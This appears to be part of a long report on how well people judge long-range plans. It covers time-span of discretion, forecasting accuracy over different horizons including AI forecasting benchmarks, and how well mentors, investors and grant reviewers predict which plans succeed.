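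Other researchers found similar trouble in different simulations. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, had people direct firefighting units against a simulated forest fire. When Brehmer delayed the units' reports, people lost more of the forest, and they rarely compensated by letting the units act on their own observations. Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, made 48 people mayor of a simulated town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. Some made the town prosper and others ruined it, and their intelligence test scores did little to predict which. The unsuccessful mayors tended to jump from one visible problem to the next and neglect the side effects of their actions.

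### Whether practice helps

Practice helps with parts of the problem. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people played a simulated market repeatedly, and their average results improved. But more complicated feedback in the market lowered practised players' results as much as new players'. The practised players had improved without learning why the market went through booms and busts.

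Experience outside the laboratory also has a mixed record. In another of Dörner's simulations, about development aid in West Africa, business executives did better than students. Among Sterman's players, who included executives used to making investment decisions, even the best score was more than four times the ideal one. Participants in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) couldn't handle the task's complications, even though the reasons they gave for their decisions showed they were aware of them.

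People seem to learn more from explanations than from results. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that telling people only how they did on such tasks didn't improve their performance. In this experiment, people who received cognitive feedback, information about how the parts of the task affect one another, performed best. People who received guidance in advance came second. If that holds for real projects, an overseer would learn more from one careful account of why a year-long plan failed than from a list of which plans failed.

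Simulation might also supply some of the missing experience. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched a simulated random process play out many times and then judged its probabilities quite accurately, on problems that people usually get wrong. A manager could similarly run a simulated twelve-week changeover twenty times in a day. But somebody who had seen real changeovers would have to build the surprises that occur in them into the simulation.

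All of these simulations compress years into hours. The players saw the next result at once and could remember what they had done, so their difficulty was connecting causes with effects several turns apart. Real overseers have the same difficulty, and they also have to wait for results while colleagues leave and memories fade. On the other hand, they can ask for advice or build a model, and most can share the work. The experiments show that a delay built into a system misleads capable people, but they don't measure how much worse a judge gets as a plan stretches from three weeks to twelve.

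### How far ahead experts look

Experience might make up for some of these problems if it taught people to think further ahead. Chess players have long argued about whether masters see more moves ahead or just better ones, and the question is hard to settle because nobody can watch a player think. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this with a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, trying to get four in a row.

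The researchers built a computer model of a player. The model scores positions by their features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, explores the most promising sequences of moves and drops the poor ones. It also sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model's settings until it chose moves as a given person did, then measured how many moves ahead it searched. They tested the model against people's response times and eye movements as well as their choices.

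Planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones. Stronger players also remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately. So practice can extend how far ahead a person thinks, at least in a game.

A game is a very easy environment to learn in, however, because the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and each game ends within minutes. The players could therefore learn from hundreds of complete games, and nobody had to judge a game longer than any they had played. The study shows that people look further ahead in a familiar kind of problem as they master it, but an overseer's difficulty begins with unfamiliar problems. The extra depth was also only a few moves, whereas a twelve-week plan may have dozens of steps that depend on one another.

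### Jaques and the time-span of discretion

Jaques thought the limit on how far ahead people can work was much more important, and much less open to change by practice. He developed the idea from the 1950s while advising Glacier Metal, a British company with recurring pay disputes. Companies usually set pay by giving each job points for skill, effort and responsibility. Jaques proposed a single measure instead, the time-span of discretion, which is the longest time a manager leaves a subordinate to work on their own judgment.

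*Measurement of Responsibility* (1969) describes how an analyst measures the time-span of a job. Laner, Grossman and Baker spent 18 months testing the method in Californian factories. When a job has several tasks under way at once, the analyst asks the worker's manager which task has the most distant deadline, and the time allowed for that task is the time-span. If a factory manager has five years to install a new production line, the time-span is five years, even if running the factory takes up most of the manager's day.

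For a job in which tasks arrive one at a time, the analyst works out how long slightly poor work could go unnoticed. One of Jaques's examples is a clerk who checks invoices. The clerk's manager can't at first say how many the clerk should check in a day, but agrees that five would be very slow and fifty very good, and settles on 30 to 35. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day is slightly too slow, and would be 10 to 20 invoices behind after about two weeks. The manager would notice at roughly that point, so the time-span is about two weeks.

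Jaques believed that these time-spans fall into natural bands, and that jobs in different bands call for different kinds of thinking. In the lowest band, people work directly on concrete things. In the fourth, a designer may have to set aside an existing machine and imagine another that works on different principles. The bands in the table come from Ivanov's *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*. The military equivalents come from Worth and Brooks's *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (1983).

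| Level | Time-span of the job | Military command at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day to 3 months | Below company |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | Company |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Battalion |
| 4 | 2 to 5 years | Brigade |
| 5 | 5 to 10 years | Division |
| 6 | 10 to 20 years | Corps |
| 7 | 20 to 50 years | Army |

Jaques also thought that each person has a capability that puts them in one of these bands and grows with age along a predictable, inborn curve, whatever their education. On his chart, somebody at the top of level 2 at 20 will reach the top of level 5 by 70. Most adults never get past level 4. In a healthy organisation, each manager works exactly one level above the people they manage, and each person's capability matches their job. Jaques, Bygrave and Lee (2001) extended the scheme to planning in *Aligning Multiple Time Horizons and Multiple Functions in Strategic Planning and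 Budgeting*. They proposed that the head of a large corporation set a 25-year plan, with milestones at twelve, seven, three and one years.

Under the theory, the twelve-week billing plan falls just inside the lowest band, so its supervisor should be at level 2, where the longest task takes between three months and a year. A manager whose job never involves a task longer than three weeks is at the same level as the work and shouldn't be supervising it.

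The theory doesn't say that the manager lacks the ability, though. The time-span describes the manager's job, capability is what Jaques thought the manager could handle, and planning experience is the plans the manager has seen through. The three can differ widely. Someone with a three-week job and three weeks' planning experience might, on Jaques's account, be quite capable of working a year ahead. Kahneman and Klein would doubt that this person could yet judge a year-long plan by intuition, and Jaques partly agreed. In a passage that Worth and Brooks quote, he wrote that a 25-year-old with the potential for level 5 shows it in imagination and creativity, while their judgment is still faulty.

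### Pay and rank are not judgment

The best evidence for time-span concerns pay and rank. Ivanov reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 between the time-spans of people's jobs and the pay they considered fair, across different occupations in the same area. Laner and colleagues, who had no stake in the theory, agreed that time-spans are longer at higher levels of an organisation. They thought the method was promising for managers, whose work is hard to score with the usual points systems.

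They were less impressed with the measure at lower levels. Workers with the same time-span disagreed more about fair pay, and equally competent analysts got different results for the same jobs. At Glacier itself, the workers on wages refused to let time-span determine their pay. The measure also depends on a single task. Laner and colleagues discuss a factory manager whose time-span Jaques put at five years because of some planning and development work. In their own studies, running a factory involved no task longer than a year and a half. An analyst who missed the planning and development work, which took up little of the manager's time, would get a result 70% too low.

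Even a perfect correlation between time-span and pay wouldn't show that people with long time-spans have good judgment. Companies give long projects to senior people, and senior people expect more money, so the correlation would appear even if senior managers judged long plans no better than their juniors.

The military study supports the same conclusion. Worth and Brooks, two American officers, interviewed army and Coast Guard commanders at three levels and concluded that the theory applied to them. They also found that constant preparation for combat had shortened the commanders' time-spans. It is very unlikely that this preparation made the commanders less able to think years ahead. A person's time-span can change because the job has changed, so time-span is a doubtful measure of the person.

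There is much less evidence that capability predicts success, and most of it comes from people who favour the theory. Ivanov, who discussed the theory with Jaques, summarises several studies and takes all of them as support. John Isaac gave problems to more than 500 people and found that they solved them in distinct ways, with few people in between, which supports the idea of separate levels. But they solved the problems in a laboratory, and the problems had nothing to do with plans lasting months. Gillian Stamp's 1988 study for the US Department of Defense concluded that managers' capability grows at broadly predictable rates, which again is little evidence of the quality of their decisions.

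The most relevant study in Ivanov's summary is Sandra King's 1997 doctoral thesis on family businesses that had passed to a new leader. King found that the difference in assessed capability between the old and new leaders was associated with the change in sales by the third year. This is a real-world outcome, observed years after the change of leader. But sales depend on much besides judgment, and running a business is a different task from assessing someone else's plan for one.

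Another thesis, by Alison Brause, rated American presidential candidates by the structure of their arguments in debates. The candidate with the higher rating won five of seven elections. In the other two, the ratings were equal and the younger candidate won, which Ivanov also counts in the theory's favour. Coin tosses would pick all five winners about once in 32 attempts, so the result is suggestive at most. In any case, winning an election shows that a candidate can persuade voters, and many winners have had bad long-term plans.

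In the master's thesis *Time for the organization*, Borg (2005) examined five companies that had hired a Swedish consultancy to apply the theory, and judged that the cases supported it. Borg chose them from about a hundred clients of the consultancy, which existed to sell the theory. Cases selected this way can show how people use the method, but they are weak evidence of whether it works.

In a fair test, researchers would give the same long plans to people with different time-spans but similar seniority and experience, record their judgments, and wait for the outcomes. None of the studies in Ivanov's summary did this. The rule that a manager should have a longer span than a subordinate is therefore a reasonable guess about how to organise work, but its value for judging plans is untested.

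### A five-year plan that takes five months to write

It is also unclear what time-span measures. Donald Brooks, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, pointed out in 1994 that a strategic planner may take five months to write a five-year plan. The task then has a time-span of five months, not five years. In *Time Span of Discretion Matters, and not Complexity*, a practitioner's blog post broadly sympathetic to Jaques, Christian asks whether somebody with a three-month horizon could write the plan if only the writing time counts.

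A reader of the blog defended the theory by arguing that managers can't delegate their planning, so whoever has to deliver the results in five years should also be responsible for the plan. On this view, that person's longest task lasts five years, including the five months of writing. If a separate planner only helps with the document, the planner's time-span depends on the planner's own longest task.

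This keeps the measure usable by making it a measure of accountability, which may be good enough for traditional managers. It fits badly when one party writes the plan, another approves it and a third carries it out. An AI agent can draft a five-year plan in minutes, and a committee can approve it in an afternoon. Under the reader's definition, neither has a five-year time-span unless someone holds them accountable for the result.

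Accountability may still be worth having, for the reasons Kahneman and Klein give. A person who has to answer for a plan in its fifth year will at least find out how it went. Executives who approve five-year plans and change jobs every two years can approve dozens without learning whether any of them worked.

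## Forecasting records and the decline of accuracy with time

Anyone who approves a plan is predicting, at least implicitly, that it will work. Companies seldom score such predictions, but researchers have scored forecasts of elections, wars and prices for decades. Prediction is only one part of judgment, but these records show how its accuracy changes as people forecast further ahead.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the manager gives the twelve-week billing plan a 90% chance of success. The manager scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the plan succeeds and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

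An average Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. Ana, who ranked ten plans perfectly but was far too optimistic, would average 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 Ben would get by giving every plan 50%. The score also depends on how predictable the events are. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of a hundred events, two of which happen, averages 0.02 without knowing which two would happen. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

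### Experts at one to five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting and scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically had a doctorate, and they averaged twelve years' experience in their field. Each judged four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it. Most questions offered three possible futures, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, experts judged whether the governing party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority, and whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Other questions covered taxes, defence spending, coups and borders. The main forecasting ranges were one, three and five years.

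The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each possible outcome a one-in-three chance, though they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Years of experience made no difference. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) recall that specialists struggled to outdo experts from other fields. When forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions, the specialists also had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation, which assigns each outcome a probability equal to its past frequency.

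The experts' accuracy fell less over time than Tetlock's later description suggests. He wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite the project for that finding. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gives the scores, which convert roughly as follows.

| Forecasters and range | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
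|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Many of the questions came in pairs, such as the next election and the one after it, so the comparison is fairer than most. The experts' accuracy fell only a little, mainly because it was already poor at one year, which is discouraging for an overseer. If their errors had grown in proportion to the range, as the simple noise model assumed, their 16% would have dropped to about 7%. But their small lead in discrimination disappeared.

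### Five, ten and twenty-five years

Tetlock had also asked a few people to look much further ahead, and by 2022 all their 25-year forecasts could be checked. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being right.

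On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and generalists 0.057 (lower is better). Most of the specialists' advantage came from discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. When specialists put a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

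Errors also grew faster on borders, where scores worsened by about 0.005 for each extra year, against 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster on the topic where expertise gave no edge at short range. This pattern rests on only two topics, but if it held more widely, an overseer could test whether specialists are good at judging short plans in a field before trusting them with long ones. The two topics also differed in how often change occurred. Over 25 years, borders changed in 23% of the cases and countries went nuclear in 12%. A forecaster who always gave those frequencies would have scored 0.17 on borders and 0.10 on nuclear weapons, so some of the difference in how fast errors grew would have appeared regardless of expertise.

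Of the 42 cases in the nuclear forecasts, one had gone nuclear after five years, four after ten and five after 25. For the same comparison, always giving the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance, would have produced error scores of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.10. The specialists scored about 0.02 at five years, matching this rule, and did much better than it at ten and 25. Everyone's raw error tended to grow with time, but so did the specialists' lead over the rule. The specialists couldn't have named the year in which North Korea would test a bomb, but their knowledge of which countries to worry about was still useful 25 years later.

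The forecasters also tended to allow too little for the extra time. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for five years gave lower figures for the longer periods than this formula implies, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear specialists' figures were closest to the formula's. A manager who expects a twelve-week plan to go as smoothly as a three-week one makes the same mistake.

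These results come from a small, hurried exercise. Only nine of the forecasters were specialists on borders, and people spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The exercise shows that some people can judge some subjects 25 years ahead, but not how common such subjects are.

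### Why older predictions are hard to score

A bigger record of long-range forecasts would help, and people were publishing predictions about the year 2000 by the 1960s. Muehlhauser looked for scorable collections of forecasts and reported for Open Philanthropy that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many of the predictions are too vague, such as one from 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others are precise but hard to check because nobody kept the right statistics. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple rule or poll from the time to compare their forecasts with. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

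A vaguely worded forecast can do harm long before anyone tries to score it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Nobody gave Kennedy those odds, and he went ahead with the invasion, which failed disastrously.

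Careful scoring after the fact can go wrong as well. Muehlhauser commissioned a study that treated every prediction as a claim about when something would first happen. One prediction, from 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecaster was close, but the study marked the prediction as wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

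Business plans have the same faults. Nobody can score a promise of "a smooth transition to the new billing system", but anyone with the records can check a specific prediction about the invoices at the end of week twelve. Writing down how a plan will be tested before it is approved takes some effort. Most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants were too loosely worded to be scored reliably, partly because what matters most to a grant is hardest to state precisely.

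### Days to months

A twelve-week plan falls within the range for which there is the most forecasting data. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as they would be by chance. Just before it closed, they were nearly always right. The project's superforecasters, whom it picked for their strong records, were well above chance at 375 days and about as accurate then as at 125 days. The extra eight months made little difference to their accuracy, although the questions that stayed open for a year may have been unlike those that closed within weeks.

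Differences in difficulty between questions can reverse the apparent effect of time on accuracy. Suppose forecasters predict whether a ferry strike will end within two weeks and whether a certain country will leave the United Nations within a year. Their score on the strike question falls from 0.25 on the first day to 0.16 a week later (lower is better). Their score on the United Nations question falls from 0.02 at the start to 0.01 in the last two weeks. Forecasts on both questions improve as the deadlines approach, but pooling them makes people seem far more accurate a year ahead than two weeks ahead.

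In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two sites used mostly by hobbyists. The forecasts were made between a day and ten years ahead. When niplav pooled all the forecasts on each site, their error was almost uncorrelated with how far ahead they were made (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). On PredictionBook, forecasts were slightly more accurate for longer-running questions than for shorter ones. When niplav followed each question separately, forecasts on both sites generally improved as the date came closer, as expected.

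The pooled data also can't show how far ahead people can forecast better than chance. Estimates of that limit ranged from one day to 18 years, depending on the site and the curve that niplav fitted. A company that compared its record on long and short projects could be misled in the same way. If it tends to approve long projects only when they are routine, such as building another standard warehouse, its managers will seem to judge long projects unusually well.

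Comparing early and late forecasts of the same question is fairer than comparing forecasts of different questions, but late forecasters may just be reading the news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by dropping forecasts made in the last three hours and comparing AI models with a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. It covered 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sports. Both the market and the models grew more accurate as the outcome approached. Several models beat the market when the event was still far off, but the market incorporated late news faster and overtook them. Because the market was subject to the same uncertainty at each moment, the comparison separates a forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the question, which a raw Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast) can't do.

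### Moving only the date

A cleaner experiment would ask the same question about several different dates. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built this into *ForecastBench*, a running test of people and AI models. For questions based on public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, forecasters give eight probabilities, for dates between a week and ten years away. The superforecasters answered in mid-2024, so their three-year forecasts can be scored in 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest ranges. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but this skew is almost unavoidable in a test that began in 2024.

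On those mostly short ranges, AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, whose scores had to be extrapolated from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters finished very slightly ahead of the ten best bots, by a margin that chance could easily explain. An overseer can therefore get a good second opinion from AI on whether a supplier will raise its prices next month. It is not yet known whether AI also matches the best people at three or five years.

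Some newer evidence on human forecasters covers a range of about three years. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions related to threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall. As in Tetlock's first project, knowing a field well didn't make people better at predicting it.

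Simulated worlds let researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting for real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a computer game in which rival civilizations build cities, trade and fight. They gave AI models a report on the game at turn 60 and asked the same kinds of question about seven later dates, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. One question was whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 at the nearest date, peaked at 0.287 at the fifth and was 0.264 at the last. At the last date, the models would have scored better on average by answering 50% every time.

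The models were too confident about the most distant dates. When forecasting how much gold a civilization would hold, a model also gave a low estimate, meant to have only a 10% chance of being too high. At the two most distant dates, it was too high about half the time. Errors on numerical questions grew 4.8-fold between the first date and the last, partly because treasuries and cities grow as a game goes on. The models had read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain the errors. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Ten people also tried 24 of the numerical questions and did about as well as if they had spread their probabilities evenly, but ten people are far too few to show how human judgment changes with range.

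### Events nobody steers

Unlike someone forecasting an election, an overseer can often change the outcome they predict. Suppose the manager predicts at week three that 2% of the new system's invoices will be wrong, and the agent fixes the rounding rule because of the warning. The prediction turns out to be false, so the manager's Brier score gets worse even though the warning prevented the errors. Forecasting records may therefore make long plans look harder to oversee than they are, at least where a warning can arrive in time to help.

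To approve a plan, the manager also needs to know what will happen if the company adopts it, compared with what will happen if it doesn't, which is harder than predicting whether something will happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on "if" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the models had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters. Even a good answer to an "if" question can mislead. If companies start long billing projects mainly when they have money and staff to spare, such projects will often succeed, and a forecaster will correctly predict success without knowing whether the plan itself is good.

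Researchers can reload a saved game of Freeciv, change one thing and play it forward again. Lee and colleagues have tried this by switching a civilization's government or giving it 500 extra gold, though so far only as a demonstration with AI models. A company can't replay its twelve weeks, so it never sees what would have happened without the plan.

None of these records includes the length of the longest plan each forecaster had carried out. The nearest substitute is expertise in the subject, which helped on questions about nuclear weapons but on hardly any others. The forecasting questions were also written by people who had no stake in making one answer look likely, such as a rise in protests in Niger, whereas someone who writes a billing plan usually wants the manager to believe it will work.

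## How well managers, investors and mentors pick plans that succeed

Founders and scientists who apply for money also want reviewers to believe in their plans. A few organisations have kept their reviewers' judgments long enough for researchers to compare them with the outcomes, usually several years later. As with the forecasting records, nobody noted how long the reviewers' own plans had been, so the studies can't show whether experience with longer plans would have helped.

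### One paragraph about a start-up

The cleanest of these records comes from the Venture Mentoring Service, a free programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that teaches people to start companies. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) examines how 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives judged 537 ventures from short summaries, without meeting the founders. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or enterprise software.

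An earlier version of the paper, *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015), covers 652 ventures that joined the mentoring program between 2005 and 2012. A staff member described each venture in a jargon-free paragraph and sent it to about 144 mentors. One paragraph described software that would diagnose a medical condition from physical measurements. Each mentor decided independently whether to volunteer to help, and on average six did. When the researchers checked in the summer of 2014, 22% of the ventures had reached regular sales.

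The programme kept the judgments from affecting the results. Founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and each venture started with two to four mentors regardless of that number. The average venture met its mentors only about three times.

Mentors' interest weakly predicted whether a venture would reach sales. When the share of interested mentors was one standard deviation higher, or about four more volunteers, the chance of reaching sales was just under four percentage points higher. Ventures that had already registered a company, which anyone could have found out with one question, were 32 points more likely to reach sales, other things being equal. The comparison is a little unfair to the mentors, because registration partly reflects how far along a venture is.

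The evidence for the sector difference is weak, at least in the 2015 version. One standard deviation of extra interest went with an increase of 5.6 points in the research-heavy sectors and 2.4 in the others. The gap between those figures is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The pattern within the research-heavy sectors is more persuasive, where the increase was 12 points for ventures based on academic research and 4 for the rest.

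### Whether the judge should know the field

The 2015 version also concluded that knowing the industry wasn't critical. In the research-heavy sectors, interest from mentors in the venture's own industry didn't predict sales, while interest from other mentors predicted them well. But only about 30 mentors from the industry read each summary, compared with 110 from outside it, and fewer than one mentor in twenty volunteers for a given venture. On average, one or two mentors from the industry would have volunteered, so one more person having the time to do so could double the count.

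Scott and colleagues then counted anyone who had ever worked in the industry as a specialist. This gave two groups of about 70, and the difference between them was no longer statistically reliable. The abstract of the 2020 version keeps the sector finding and doesn't mention industry expertise. The safest reading is that a large group of outsiders can judge such summaries reasonably well. The results don't justify avoiding specialists.

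*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) examined 5,769 proposals sent between 2012 and 2018 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research. Reviewers scored the proposals independently. The study tracked the funded projects for at least five years, counting publications, citations and online attention. Taken together, the reviewers' scores predicted these results weakly or not at all.

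Reviewers' scores did predict results when a proposal was close to the reviewer's own published work. The researchers measured closeness with a language model that compared the two texts. An endocrinologist's work, for example, scored as very close to a proposal on treating pre-diabetes and very far from one on brain disorders. Among the closest quarter of reviewers, each step down the five-step scale went with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. The other reviewers' scores had no reliable relation to the results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* were no better at predicting them.

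Close experts were much better at identifying weak proposals than strong ones. Their low scores were more accurate than other reviewers', but their top scores were less accurate because they overrated many proposals in their own field. Franzoni and colleagues couldn't establish why, but the experts may have overestimated their field's importance or been trying to help it win funding.

The foundation didn't assign proposals at random, so experts may have received ones that were easier to judge. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, a registered experiment scheduled for the winter of 2025–26, uses random assignment to deal with this problem.

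The two studies probably disagree about expertise because their judges read such different material. MIT's staff removed the technical language from their summaries and rarely questioned whether the technology would work, so specialists had little chance to use their knowledge. A grant proposal is full of technical claims, and a specialist may know that another laboratory has already tried the method and failed. The billing plan is more like the grant proposal, so its manager would do better to ask somebody who has replaced a billing system than to ask an eminent executive. The manager should take objections from someone with that experience more seriously than their enthusiasm.

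### An investor with more to go on

Professional investors see much more than a paragraph about each company. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of a Chicago firm that makes small investments in very young companies, mostly in the American Midwest. The firm considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. It analysed 366 in depth, scoring each on its team, market, product and prospects for further funding or sale, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan then checked how the companies had fared by March 2024, two to nine years after the firm first saw them. The table gives the results for companies in the firm's target region.

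| The firm's decision | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million | Raised at least $25 million | Apparently failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without scoring | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Scored, then rejected | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Scored and funded | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

The firm's choices look good at every stage, although the small difference in failure rates between the last two groups could be chance. The firm did well even though it invested mostly in software, consumer products, digital health and finance, which include the sectors where MIT's mentors struggled. It may have had better information than the mentors, since it studied the founders and how customers responded to the product. But money raised can also make an investor's judgment look better than it is. If investors share the same tastes, including mistaken ones, a company that appeals to one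 will raise money from others whether or not it has a good business.

The team and product scores also predicted success at different stages. A strong team score predicted that a company would raise its first million, but not that it would raise ten million or survive. A strong product score predicted the larger sums and a lower risk of failure. An investor who learned mainly from early results would therefore give founders too much weight, and Jang and Kaplan think investors make this mistake. An overseer who judged long plans by their first checkpoint could make it too, by favouring whatever produces a good start.

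Judges did much worse at a business plan competition in Nigeria. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard* (David McKenzie and Dario Sansone, 2019) compared the judges' scores for the written plans with how the businesses were doing three years later. The scores had no correlation with survival, employment, sales or profits. A few facts about the entrepreneurs, such as their age, sex, ability and line of business, predicted these outcomes slightly. Machine learning with far more data did not do noticeably better, so the judges were probably not overlooking an obvious signal. Much of what determined how the businesses did was not yet visible when the judges scored the plans.

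### The plans nobody carried out

In most such studies, researchers see results only for the plans that somebody approved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave money to at least 95% of the applications scored in the top tenth but only about 3% of those between the 35th and 40th percentiles, according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. If reviewers had rejected a brilliant proposal, the data would not have revealed their mistake.

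Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, studied 102,740 NIH grants that had scored in the top fifth. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in how often other scientists cited the resulting papers. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. The researchers suggested that the NIH identify the top fifth and then choose among them by lottery.

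Comparing only the best-scored proposals can understate how well reviewers judge research. Similarly, height is a huge advantage in basketball, but it predicts much less about who is best within a team of very tall players. If reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with results among all applicants, and both followed bell curves, the correlation among the top-scored fifth would be only about 0.26.

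The same calculation can be run backwards. A correlation of 0.1 among the top fifth, which explains 1% of the variation, corresponds to about 0.2 among all applicants. This estimate is rough because citations don't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that looking only at the top fifth roughly halved the reviewers' measured skill, which would have been low even among all applicants. An earlier analysis of the same data found a clearer relationship when it included grants with worse scores. Reviewers in other programmes may also do better. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 projects funded from 2,063 applications.

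Selection also affects the venture studies. At MIT, mentors' interest no longer predicted sales when the sample was limited to ventures that had won money from professional investors. Jang and Kaplan cite an earlier study of a successful investment firm, which found that the firm's scores for the companies it funded were unrelated to how those companies turned out. A company that tracked only the plans its managers approved could likewise conclude that their judgment was worthless, even though they had already rejected the worst plans.

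Franzoni and colleagues tried to correct for selection statistically. They first estimated each proposal's chance of being funded, then allowed for that chance when relating scores to results. This required a factor that affected funding but not the research itself, and they used the number of proposals on the reviewer's desk that month. Their correction depends on the assumption that busy reviewers received neither better nor worse proposals than others.

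### When a judgment changes the result

Approved plans usually receive money, which helps them succeed. The Nigerian competition gives an unusually clear measure of this effect because the organisers chose some winners at random from the semi-finalists. Winners received almost $50,000 on average. In a separate study of the competition, McKenzie (2017) found that winning raised the chance of having a business with ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. If the organisers had funded only the highest-scored plans, anyone comparing winners with losers would have mistaken the effect of the grants for the judges' skill at picking plans.

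Criticism can change results too. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell (2017) studied 4,328 ventures in 96 competitions where founders presented their plans to expert judges. The judges' rankings predicted which ventures would later raise money, hire people and be sold or listed on a stock exchange. In 35 of the competitions, the organisers privately told the losers where they had ranked. Losers in the bottom half were 12% to 26% more likely, depending on the estimate, to abandon their ventures than similar losers who hadn't been told.

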